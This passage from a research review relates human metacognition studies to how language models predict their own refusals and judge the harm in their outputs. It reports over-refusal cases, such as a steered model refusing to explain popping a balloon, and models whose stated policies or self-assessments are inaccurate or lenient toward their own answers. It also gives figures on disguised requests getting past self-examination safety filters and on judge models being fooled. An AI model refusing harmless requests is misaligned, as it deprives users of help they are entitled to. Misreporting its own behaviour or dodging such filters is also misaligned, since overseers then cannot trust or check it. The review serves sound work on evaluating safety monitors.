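Researchers can equalise task performance instead of correcting for it with the M-ratio. Fleming, Weil and colleagues did this in 2010 by adjusting the difficulty of a visual task for each person. People who did equally well still differed considerably in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Dolan (2012) review this and other work in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* and conclude that metacognitive accuracy can vary separately from performance. *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure* reports the same for a task in which people judged the average motion of a cloud of dots.

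Brain injury can make people worse at judging which of their answers are right without making the answers less accurate. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* compared patients who had damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex with healthy people. On a visual task, the patients were as accurate and, on average, as confident as the healthy people, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. On a memory task, their confidence was as good a guide as the healthy people's.

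In blindsight, the extreme case, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can respond to things there. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts the early experiments with a patient known as DB. When DB guessed where a light had flashed, he pointed close to the right place. He could also distinguish an X from an O at a rate well above chance. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes blindsight as a fairly normal d′ with a very low meta-d′, meaning that such patients are not much more likely to be right when they are confident.

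*Seeing without Seeing?* raises the possibility that these patients see very faintly but answer "no" when asked a yes-or-no question about anything unclear. Blindsight would then be partly due to response bias. But bias does not explain everything. *The nature of blindsight* points out that patients are better at saying which of two things appeared than at saying whether anything appeared, even after a correction for the difference between the two tasks.

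### Do the least skilled have the least insight?

Kruger and Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it, because judging how well you did takes the same skill as doing it well. They tested people on tasks such as logic and grammar and asked them to estimate how they ranked. According to figures cited in *The Regulation of Task Performance*, the lowest-scoring quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile but were at the 12th.

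Most of that gap could arise without the worst performers having any special lack of insight. The lowest quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition. Suppose everyone puts themselves at about the 65th percentile, with random differences unrelated to skill. The lowest quarter will overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the highest quarter, at about the 88th percentile, will underestimate themselves by 23. The worst performers would look deluded even though everyone was equally ignorant of their rank. Regression to the mean exaggerates the pattern, because some people land in the lowest quarter through bad luck on one test and would do better on another. Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that this regression, combined with a general tendency to think oneself above average, accounts for the pattern.

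Kruger and Dunning replied that Krueger and Mueller had used unreliable tests, whose scores depend more on luck. In 2008 Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, corrected for test reliability and found that poor performers still overestimated themselves substantially. The overestimation therefore seems to be real. It is less certain that lack of skill causes it, because if people generally rated themselves above average, the worst performers would also overestimate themselves the most.

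### Models answering factual questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early, mostly positive account of how well language models judge their own answers. They had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Cacioli cites this work as showing that models can distinguish the questions they get right from those they get wrong. The trained predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were poorly calibrated.

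We cannot infer how informative a model's confidence is from its accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli gave four small open models 8,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, rather than by anything the models said. The table shows how much this measure reduced uncertainty about whether an answer was correct, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), at a temperature of 1.

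| Model | Correct on TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Gemma was the most accurate model on TriviaQA, but its confidence was the least informative. This matters if a user can discard doubtful answers. When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better than Gemma, with 82.8% of answers right compared with 80.1%.

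The results do not establish that better models have worse confidence. Earlier versions of the study reported that the two rankings were exact opposites, but Cacioli withdrew the claim in July 2026 after finding a fault in the grading. The automatic scorer often rejected correct answers that came inside longer sentences. For one model, it rejected 53% of the answers that human graders had accepted. With corrected grades, the rank correlation is −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. A judge model that misses harm in long answers could similarly produce a false finding about safety labels.

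How much information a model's confidence carries also depends on the subject. For all four models, it carried the least in science and technology. Gemma's figure ranged from 0.079 in that subject to 0.275 in popular culture, so one overall figure would be a poor guide to either.

As Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1, all four models got fewer answers right. The confidence of three of the models stayed about as informative, but that of Llama-3-8B-Base became considerably more informative.

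Training can instead improve monitoring while barely changing performance. Park and colleagues made copies of a model with small random changes to the weights. They scored each copy on whether it answered correctly and whether it was right about knowing the answer, then adjusted the original's weights towards those of the better copies. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the d′ of its claims to know an answer rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%. To test whether the model had only learned which questions sound familiar, a cue that also misleads people, they taught models made-up facts before the training. The training used ordinary trivia, but it also improved the models' judgments about the made-up facts.

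The wording of a prompt can shift a model's bias, usually with little effect on its resolution. Servajean and Servajean told three models that one of the two answers to a question was risky to give, and in most cases the models then gave that answer less often. Their d′ on the task clearly changed in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

### What the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery adds

The four models in Cacioli's signal-detection study date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery covers 20 models, most of them larger and newer. It records whether a model keeps or withdraws each multiple-choice answer after giving it, instead of using the answer's log-probability. Cacioli then subtracts the share of right answers withdrawn from the share of wrong answers withdrawn. This is a hit rate minus a false-alarm rate, the same calculation that showed that Finley's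 tornado forecasts had some value.

Eight models withdrew wrong answers substantially more often than right ones. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 39 percentage points. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept almost all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although on four of the tasks all of its answers were right.

Cacioli suggests that the models that kept every answer may have monitored their answers without acting on the result, but the data do not show whether they monitored at all. A model that keeps every answer may be unable to tell which ones are wrong, or it may be good at telling but have a very high threshold for withdrawing. A graded confidence rating could distinguish the two. The data also do not show whether R1 monitored its answers on the tasks where it made no mistakes, because there were no wrong answers for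 it to pick out.

The battery also included six trick questions about an invented world. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was right.

Across all the models in the battery, accuracy and monitoring were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was 13th in accuracy and 2nd in monitoring. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted and cites the withdrawn result as support, but that is a stronger claim than the battery's own data support.

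Model size did not consistently predict monitoring either. On the task designed to test calibration, monitoring improved with size among the GPT-5.4 models, declined among the Qwen models and stayed level among the Gemma models. However, the largest Qwen model was a coding version, so the Qwen models differed in more than size.

Monitoring also varied greatly by task. Sonnet 4.6's difference was 8 points on a learning task and 93 on one that included comparing numbers. Each model answered each question only once, so some of this variation may be noise. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people who monitored themselves well on one visual task tended to do so on another, even though their performance on the two was not related in this way. A language model that judges its medical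 advice well may be much worse at judging its code.

### Hypotheses about safety labels

None of these experiments measured harm, but each suggests a hypothesis about how a model might misjudge the harmfulness of its own outputs.

**A polite tone may lower the harm rating without lowering the harm.** This would be like the font size effect. Suppose a model recommends the same dangerous dose of a medicine in two answers, one courteous and well written and the other curt. If it rates the courteous answer as safer, it is using a cue that does not affect the danger. Researchers would have to choose a cue that doesn't change the harm itself, as advice to see a doctor first might. They would also need to grade the dose itself, because a judge model that reacts to tone in the same way would agree with the mistaken labels and hide the problem.

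**A model may overlook changes that make all its answers more harmful.** The students Koriat tested noticed differences between word pairs but underestimated the effect of studying the whole list again. Fine-tuning or a new system prompt could likewise raise a model's harm rate from 5% to 30% while its labels still average 5%. The labels might still rank the outputs by harmfulness as well as before. Relabelling would correct the numbers, but the developer would need newly graded outputs after each change.

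**The reasons a model gives for a label may be plausible but wrong.** Its explanation might cite an answer's topic when the model tends to flag whichever answer comes last in a list. Researchers could test for this by reordering the list.

**Two equally harmful models may differ in how well they recognise harm.** If 5% of each model's outputs are harmful, one model's labels could have an AUROC of 0.9 and the other's 0.6. The same could be true of a single model in two subject areas, or before and after training. Raising the temperature might produce more harmful outputs without changing how well the labels identify them. Warning the model that missing harm has serious consequences might make it flag more outputs without making it better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

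By analogy with blindsight, a model might reliably pick the more harmful of two answers yet be unable to report the harm in either. It would then call both "safe" when it sees them separately. A high threshold for calling an answer harmful could also cause this, so researchers should ask for graded ratings before concluding that the labels contain no information.

**The most harmful models may seem to understate their harm the most, even if they have no less insight than others.** Some models will look especially harmful partly because of an unlucky sample of outputs. If a researcher selects the worst models and compares their self-ratings with that same sample, regression to the mean will exaggerate how much they understate their harm. Measuring their harm again on new outputs would remove this exaggeration. Even then, if all models rate themselves as fairly safe, the worst ones' ratings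 will be furthest from the truth, as in the objection to Kruger and Dunning.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Log-probability is a useful sign of factual accuracy because models tend to assign lower probabilities to wrong answers. There is no similar reason to expect lower probabilities for harmful answers. A model fine-tuned to give dangerous advice may assign that advice a very high probability. The results on temperature and subject area therefore might not apply to harm.

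They also might not apply to the confidence a model states in words. Servajean and Servajean note that this stated confidence can differ from the model's token probabilities. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of stated ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were one of three round numbers, so the ratings can show few small differences in confidence.

Motivation is another difference. Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations in which people had little reason to protect their self-image, so that errors would more likely reflect ignorance. Developers train chat models to be harmless and often to describe themselves that way. A false "I am harmless" could come from that training even if the model has better information, and the experiments on font size and word pairs don't show how to distinguish this from ignorance.

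People also learn from taking a test, whereas a model's weights stay fixed between conversations. Koriat's practice effect could appear only in a model that sees its earlier results in the prompt or receives further training. Fixed weights also help researchers, who can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering its previous answers.

Models learn from human writing, so they may make the same error as people for a different reason. A person may expect to remember a word printed in large type because it was easy to read, while a model that rates a polite answer as safer may only be repeating the common belief that polite people are less dangerous. Researchers could test for this by asking the model how much politeness affects harm in general, then checking whether its answer predicts the size of the error in its labels.

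## Models predicting whether they will refuse

A model's prediction that it will refuse a request is easier to check than most judgments about harm, because researchers can send the request and see whether the model refuses. Gondil did this with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B, in the most direct test so far of whether chat models can predict their own refusals.

### The experiment

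The 300 requests cover ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic has five requests that are clearly safe (Level 1), five that are edgy but benign (Level 2), ten that are borderline (Level 3), five that are likely harmful (Level 4) and five that are clearly harmful (Level 5). The Level 5 requests come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Gondil added two paraphrases of every request, for a total of 900 prompts.

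Along with each prediction, the model rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request, both from 1 to 5. It then answered the request in a new conversation. An automated classifier sorted the answers into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. The main analysis counted both full and partial refusals as refusals.

Since the signal to detect is an actual refusal, harm plays no part in the score.

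| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| d′ | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| c (negative means a lean towards predicting refusal) | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| Predictions with top confidence | 65.2% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 79.1% |
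| Correct when confidence was at the top | 96.4% | 98.3% | 89.8% | 76.3% |

An unbiased predictor with a d′ of 2.4 would be right about 88% of the time, so even GPT-5.2 could usually tell which requests it would refuse.

Sonnet 4.5's predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than Sonnet 4's, which Gondil presents as an improvement. But Sonnet 4.5's d′, which measures how well it distinguished prompts it would refuse from prompts it would answer, was slightly lower, so the gain in accuracy came from a change in bias. Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and missed only 3 that did. Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards predicting that it would answer, which helped its accuracy because both models, judging by the figures, answered about three-quarters of the prompts. Sonnet 4's errors are also more worrying for safety, because a developer who relied on its predictions would expect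 refusals that do not happen.

### High resolution with a strong bias

Llama had the second-highest d′ of the four models and the lowest accuracy. Working backwards from its d′ and c shows how that happened:

z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c = 1.645 + 0.86 ≈ 2.51, which is a hit rate of about 99%

z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c = −1.645 + 0.86 ≈ −0.79, which is a false-alarm rate of about 22%

Llama predicted nearly all of its refusals, but it also predicted that it would refuse more than a fifth of the prompts it answered. With the same sensitivity (d′) but no bias toward predicting either outcome, it would be wrong about 5% of the prompts it refused and 5% of those it answered.

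However, the 22% false-alarm rate is inconsistent with another of Gondil's results. On requests that Llama refused at most 20% of the time, its predictions were wrong 31% of the time. Llama missed hardly any refusals, so nearly all of these errors must be false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate for these requests at about 31%. These requests make up most of what Llama answered, and its predictions were even worse on requests it refused slightly more often, so the remaining requests could not bring the overall rate down to 22%.

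The overall accuracy also suggests that 22% is too low. With that false-alarm rate, Llama could have predicted correctly 80% of the time only if it refused about 8% of the prompts, although a third of them were likely or clearly harmful. With a rate of 31%, it would have refused about 37%, which is much more plausible.

The same calculation works for Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, whose implied rates match the errors that Gondil counted. The gap for Llama is far too large to be a rounding error. Llama gave 1,070 responses instead of 900 because Gondil used additional variants of the requests. The stated numbers of responses also add up to 3,770, not the reported total of 3,754. Gondil may have calculated the figures on different sets of responses, but this is a guess. If the 31% is right, Llama's d′ is about 3.0 and its c about −1.0, so it would still have good resolution and a strong bias.

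### Where the predictions go wrong

Gondil also grouped the requests by how often a model refused them across different wordings. The Claude models and GPT-5.2 predicted their behaviour correctly 94% to 100% of the time on requests they treated consistently, but only 66% to 79% of the time on requests they refused in some wordings and answered in others. Gondil reports that d′ fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary between refusing and answering. For GPT-5.2, d′ was 1.78 on requests it almost always answered and 0.51 on those it usually answered.

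These two values measure different things. If a model refused no requests in a group, it has no hit rate, because there were no refusals to predict. The usual correction for extreme counts adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the refusals, so it produces a hit rate of 0.5 / 1, or 50%, from no data. Since z(0.5) is 0, d′ then depends only on the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 3.6% of the prompts in the first group, and −z(0.036) is 1.80, almost exactly the reported d′. The 0.51 is more informative, because it shows that when GPT-5.2 refused some wordings of a request and answered others, it predicted poorly which ones it would refuse.

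Arithmetic also explains part of the lower accuracy near the boundary. A model that behaves inconsistently across three wordings refuses one or two of them, so if it makes the same prediction for all three, it can be right about at most two. GPT-5.2's 66% and 69% are close to that limit, while the Claude models did somewhat better. Gondil likewise attributes the drop more to variable behaviour than to a failure of introspection. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 75 of the 300 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. Those 75 requests account for roughly three-quarters of GPT-5.2's errors.

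Gondil also infers that model behaviour is rarely ambiguous, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But each request had three wordings, so its rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Sonnet 4 made the most errors at the level of harm where its predictions were most informative. Its predictions were wrong for 20.7% of the "likely harmful" prompts at Level 4, compared with 9.0% of the borderline prompts at Level 3. Gondil gives refusal rates of 57% for Level 4 and 0.3% for Level 3, which appear to be Sonnet 4's because they fit its total number of refusals. Always predicting a refusal at Level 4 would have been wrong 43% of the time, so an error rate of 20.7% is fairly good. Always predicting an answer at Level 3 would have been wrong 0.3% of the time, so an error rate of 9.0% is poor.

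Gondil did not ask a second model to make the same predictions, but the harm levels provide a rough substitute. If Sonnet 4 refused everything at Level 5 and nothing at Levels 1 and 2, a rule that predicts refusal for every request at Levels 4 and 5 and an answer for everything else would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4's own predictions. An outsider who could tell how harmful a request looked might therefore have done as well as the model. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar result for other kinds of behaviour.

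Accuracy also varied by topic. Gondil calls weapons the hardest topic for every model, with accuracies from 85.6% to 91.9%, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). The Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech. Gondil suggests that safety training covers hate speech more explicitly, whereas questions about weapons often have legitimate uses in history or chemistry. The experiment did not test this explanation.

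### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Gondil calls the triage scheme confidence-based routing. With Sonnet 4.5, about 770 of the 900 prompts would get the top confidence rating and skip human review, and about 13 of those predictions would be wrong. People would review the other 130 or so prompts, about 15% of the total, which would include about 26 wrong predictions, or two-thirds of the errors.

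With Llama, sending the less confident predictions to people gives them the wrong cases to review. Llama was right 76.3% of the time at top confidence and 80.0% overall, so its less confident predictions were right about 94% of the time. Most of its errors were confident predictions of refusals that did not happen. Its high d′ does not help because d′ describes its yes-or-no predictions, while routing relies on its confidence ratings.

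Gondil attributes the failure to poor calibration and recommends recalibrating overconfident models such as GPT-5.2 before using their predictions this way. Recalibration would not be enough, because it changes the probability attached to each rating without making the ratings better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. A developer would learn that Llama's top rating means 76%, and would then have to review 79% of the prompts. It would make more sense to use whether the model predicted an answer or a refusal. If Llama's false-alarm rate is 31%, its predictions that it would answer were almost always right, but only about 65% of its predicted refusals happened.

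GPT-5.2 is a milder case. About 10% of its top-confidence predictions were wrong, compared with about 17% of the rest. Top-confidence predictions accounted for 80% of its errors, but they also made up 87% of all its predictions. Its confidence contains some information, but too little to rely on for routing.

A developer can also get an early warning without asking the model anything. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations as it reads a prompt. They can predict many features of the answer before the model produces a word of it. Despite the paper's title, the probe makes the prediction, so the probe's success would not show that the model could give the same warning in words.

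### Predicting refusal is not predicting harm

Routing can miss bad decisions because it checks only whether a model can predict what it will do. If a model confidently predicts that it will explain how to make a poison and then does so, the prediction is correct and nobody reviews the answer.

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request, from under-refusal, which is answering a harmful one. In the paper's examples, researchers had altered a model's activations to adjust how it refused. The altered model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon but gave a step-by-step plan for robbing a casino. It could have predicted both responses correctly, even though both decisions were wrong.

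Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the same formula for d′ as Gondil, but they treat an unsafe request as the signal and count refusing it as a hit. Their d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. If a model refused half of all unsafe requests and half of all safe ones, and correctly predicted which ones it would refuse, its d′ would be very high by Gondil's method and zero by theirs.

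A model can also wrongly predict that it will refuse a request and then give a harmless answer. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their refusal policy for 45 categories of supposedly harmful request, then tested whether they followed it. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would refuse every request for religious proselytizing. It then complied with all ten test requests, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, which most people would not call harmful.

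Gondil asked each model to rate how harmful every request was. That rating was the best predictor of errors, though the correlation was only 0.27. But the rating concerns the request, and a model can answer a dangerous request with safe advice. Gondil did not measure how harmful the answers were.

The measured accuracy depends on whether partial refusals count as refusals. When only full refusals counted, accuracy fell to 56.8% for GPT-5.2 and by at least 15 percentage points for the Claude models. Llama's accuracy barely changed, from 80.0% to 79.7%, and it overtook GPT-5.2. The prediction prompt, "Will you refuse to answer this request?", did not define a partial refusal, so some of these errors may reflect different readings of the question. Others could come from the classifier. Gondil's spot check of 100 answers found complete agreement only for clearly safe requests and did not establish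 how accurate the classifier was on borderline cases.

Gupta and Tanwisuth distinguish more kinds of response, including asking a clarifying question and offering a safe alternative. They point out that standard tests often count a clarifying question as a refusal. Such a test would mark a model wrong if it predicted "I won't refuse" and then asked what the user needs the information for, even though the prediction was reasonable.

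### Newer models and different conditions

All four of Gondil's models now have successors, and nobody seems to have published a replication on the newer models. These might predict their own refusals better or worse, as related experiments suggest that accuracy depends on both the model and the conditions.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, affect refusals. Their 13 models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they gave the three most advanced models only 28 to 30 requests each. Every model was more willing to refuse when the system prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The threshold for refusing, c, is lower when a model is more willing to refuse, and it averaged 0.30 with the first kind of prompt and 0.55 with the second. The models' ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones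 changed much less. A model that predicts its refusals in an empty conversation, as in Gondil's experiment, could therefore be wrong about them in a product whose system prompt changes its threshold.

Rewording has a similar effect. Mittal found that GPT-4.1 refused 67% of a set of harmful requests in their original form but only 23% after changes such as translation, dialect or misspelling. Each model's stated policy stayed the same, so much of the mismatch between policies and behaviour came from the altered prompts. Overall, the rate at which behaviour matched the stated policy ranged from 25% for Llama 3.3 70B to 80% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. But Mittal's score for o4-mini leaves out 13 of the 45 categories because the model gave no usable policy for them, in some cases answering only that it could not share one.

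The closest newer test is *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, which asks 18 models whether a small change to a prompt would alter their behaviour, including whether they refuse. It compares each model's score with that of a simple predictor that ignores the individual prompt, such as one that always gives the most common answer. The best model beat this baseline by only 0.147, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This result is compatible with Gondil's high accuracies, because the score also covers maths, coding and fairness, and because predicting the effect of a small edit is harder than recognising an obvious request for help making a bomb.

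In one example from that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 had to choose which of three additions to a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse would be most likely to make it refuse. It sensibly chose an instruction to assume the worst about the request and to refuse if any misuse was possible. But in five trials with each addition, the model refused only once, when asked to give the answer in a rigid data format. Although a single refusal is weak evidence that the format mattered, the model was wrong to expect that instruction to have the strongest effect.

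With some newer systems, a refusal may not come from the model itself. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of its items. Across all the models tested, 99.4% of refusals came with a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content, which suggests that a separate filter produced them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. On one version of the task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain outcome came first. The refusal messages from the filter included no reason.

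A model may have no information about when such a filter will activate, so it could predict its own response correctly and still appear wrong. Mittal counted a block by Microsoft's Azure filter as a refusal by o4-mini. Anyone who repeats Gondil's experiment on current models would need to record filter blocks separately from refusals the model writes.

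## Models judging finished outputs, their own and others'

A model that predicts its refusals perfectly can still give a harmful answer when it does not refuse. One way to catch such answers is to have a model read each finished output and label it safe or harmful. The labeling can be done by the model that wrote the output or by a separate judge.

### From filters to training signals

An early method, self-examination, appeared in *LLM Self Defense* (2023). As *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes it, a second prompt asks the model whether the text it just wrote contains harmful content. If the model answers yes, the user sees a fixed refusal instead. The method needs no extra training, and early results suggested it stopped nearly all attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

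Later results were less favourable. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) tested the filter against seven ways of disguising a harmful request. With the filter on, disguised requests still succeeded 25%, 29% and 7% of the time against three models. For the first model, the success rate ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the disguise.

Newer systems use a model's safety judgments to select answers or to train. In *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (2025), a model writes several answers to the same request and estimates how likely each is to be harmful. If enough of them seem safe, the user gets the one with the lowest estimate. *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses a model's own safety decision as part of the reward in training. Those decisions correlated with outside judges' verdicts about as well as the judges' verdicts correlated with each other. But the judges agreed only moderately, so matching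 them may be weak evidence that the model's decisions are accurate.

### How good judge models are

*HarmMetric Eval* tests nearly 20 judges and scoring methods. Each harmful request comes with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. Some of the harmless answers refuse, warn or suggest something safer. Others answer a different request, repeat the request, or promise help ("Sure, here is a step-by-step guide") and then stop. A judge earns half credit if it rates all four harmful answers above the refusals, warnings and safer suggestions, and full credit if it rates them above all eight harmless answers.

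With four judge prompts, GPT-4o scored between 0.51 and 0.75 out of 1. It almost always rated harmful answers as more harmful than refusals, but empty promises badly misled it. Even when one prompt told it to treat empty promises as harmless, it gave them an average harm rating of 0.96 out of 1. It rated an empty promise to explain how to steal a neighbour's puppy as more harmful than an answer that listed actual methods.

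Classifiers trained specifically to detect harm scored between 0.11 and 0.61. Several missed harmful instructions presented as examples of what not to do. The top score, 0.82, came from simply counting how many words from a known harmful answer appear in the answer being tested. This method would rarely help a model check its own outputs, because there is usually no known harmful answer to compare them with.

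These scores understate how well the judges do on individual answers. If a classifier catches 87% of harmful answers and its misses are independent, it will catch four out of four only 57% of the time. A classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark separated all four harmful answers from a refusal about that often, yet it agreed with human labels on 82.5% of a separate set of answers.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 37 general-purpose models with five judge prompts on 534 items, most of them about harmful or otherwise unwanted outputs. The best judge was again GPT-4o, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and hit rate) of 0.96 out of 1. Several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well. Five specialised models did worse on average than an ordinary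 7-billion-parameter model, mainly because they could not adapt to criteria outside their training.

The two studies used different scores, so 0.75 and 0.96 are not directly comparable. The test cases also differed. *HarmMetric Eval* deliberately includes answers that are easy to misjudge, while Biskupski and Kleber had only 34 attempts to get around safeguards.

Biskupski and Kleber also asked six models to review their own verdicts and correct any mistakes. This usually made the verdicts worse, though GPT-4o's F1 fell by only 0.01. Repeating the judgment did not help much either. Over five runs, models gave the same verdict at least 95.5% of the time, so a model that makes a mistake once will probably make it again.

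Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful text, and content filters blocked so many items that Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three of OpenAI's reasoning models. A study that leaves out unjudged items may lose some of its most harmful ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on outputs from different models and from attempts to defeat safeguards. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), that audit used 6,642 human-verified labels and found that judges became substantially less reliable on this unfamiliar material. Reliability also varies with the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice.

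### When people disagree about harm

Human labels are the usual standard for testing judges, but people often disagree about what is harmful. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked parents whether models' answers to prompts about risks to children were acceptable. When a second parent labelled answers to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. Their κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.52.

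In one case, the two parents disagreed about whether GPT-5.4's reply to a lonely user who believed that a chatbot loved them was acceptable. GPT-5.4 said that it had no hidden self and encouraged the user to seek support from people, but it also offered to keep talking about the user's drawings.

A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with each other (κ = 0.55). Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had tuned each model's weight to match human labels, and a plain majority vote did worse. Still, the parents' disagreement with each other shows why a model's self-assessment can differ from a human label more than a fifth of the time and be no worse than a second person's opinion.

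### How a judge's mistakes distort the result

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Applied to harm, it becomes:

judged harm rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 30% of the harmless ones. It will call 33% of all outputs harmful. A model that correctly estimated its harm rate at 5% would then seem to be greatly understating it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct the overall rate if researchers know the judge's error rates, but the correction does not identify which outputs the judge got wrong.

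Those individual errors can make a self-assessment look worse or better than it is. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the model and a judge model each label them with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows how accurate the model's labels appear when researchers treat the judge as correct.

| | Real performance | If the judge's errors are independent | If the judge makes the same errors |
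|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 12% | 0% |

If the judge's errors are independent of the model's, the judge calls 170 outputs harmful, but 90 of those are harmless. The model correctly labels most of those 90 safe, and researchers count each of those labels as a miss. If the judge makes exactly the same errors as the model, the model's self-assessment looks perfect even though it misses a fifth of the harmful outputs.

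Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes, and a judge from the same family is probably closer to the second. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models used as judges marked an answer correct whenever they would have made the same mistake, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

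Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when models judged which answer people would prefer, those from different companies made errors about as similar as those from the same company. Neither result is about harm specifically, but both make it risky to assume that a judge from another company will make independent errors.

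### Does it matter who wrote the output?

A model may judge its own outputs too leniently for several reasons. It may be able to tell which texts it wrote (self-recognition), or tend to rate its own texts above equally good texts by others (self-preference). It may also have a shared blind spot, a kind of harm that it fails to notice both when writing and when judging any text.

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) controlled for this by using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Models mostly favoured their own wrong answers on problems they were bad at solving.

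Answers about safety are harder to check, so researchers compare how several judges rate the same answers. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues analysed 7,489 verdicts by their three judges, allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model's answers failed. The odds of a judge calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the judge had written it. A judge that would otherwise reject 30% of answers would reject about 23% of its own. This modest effect did not substantially change how the models ranked.

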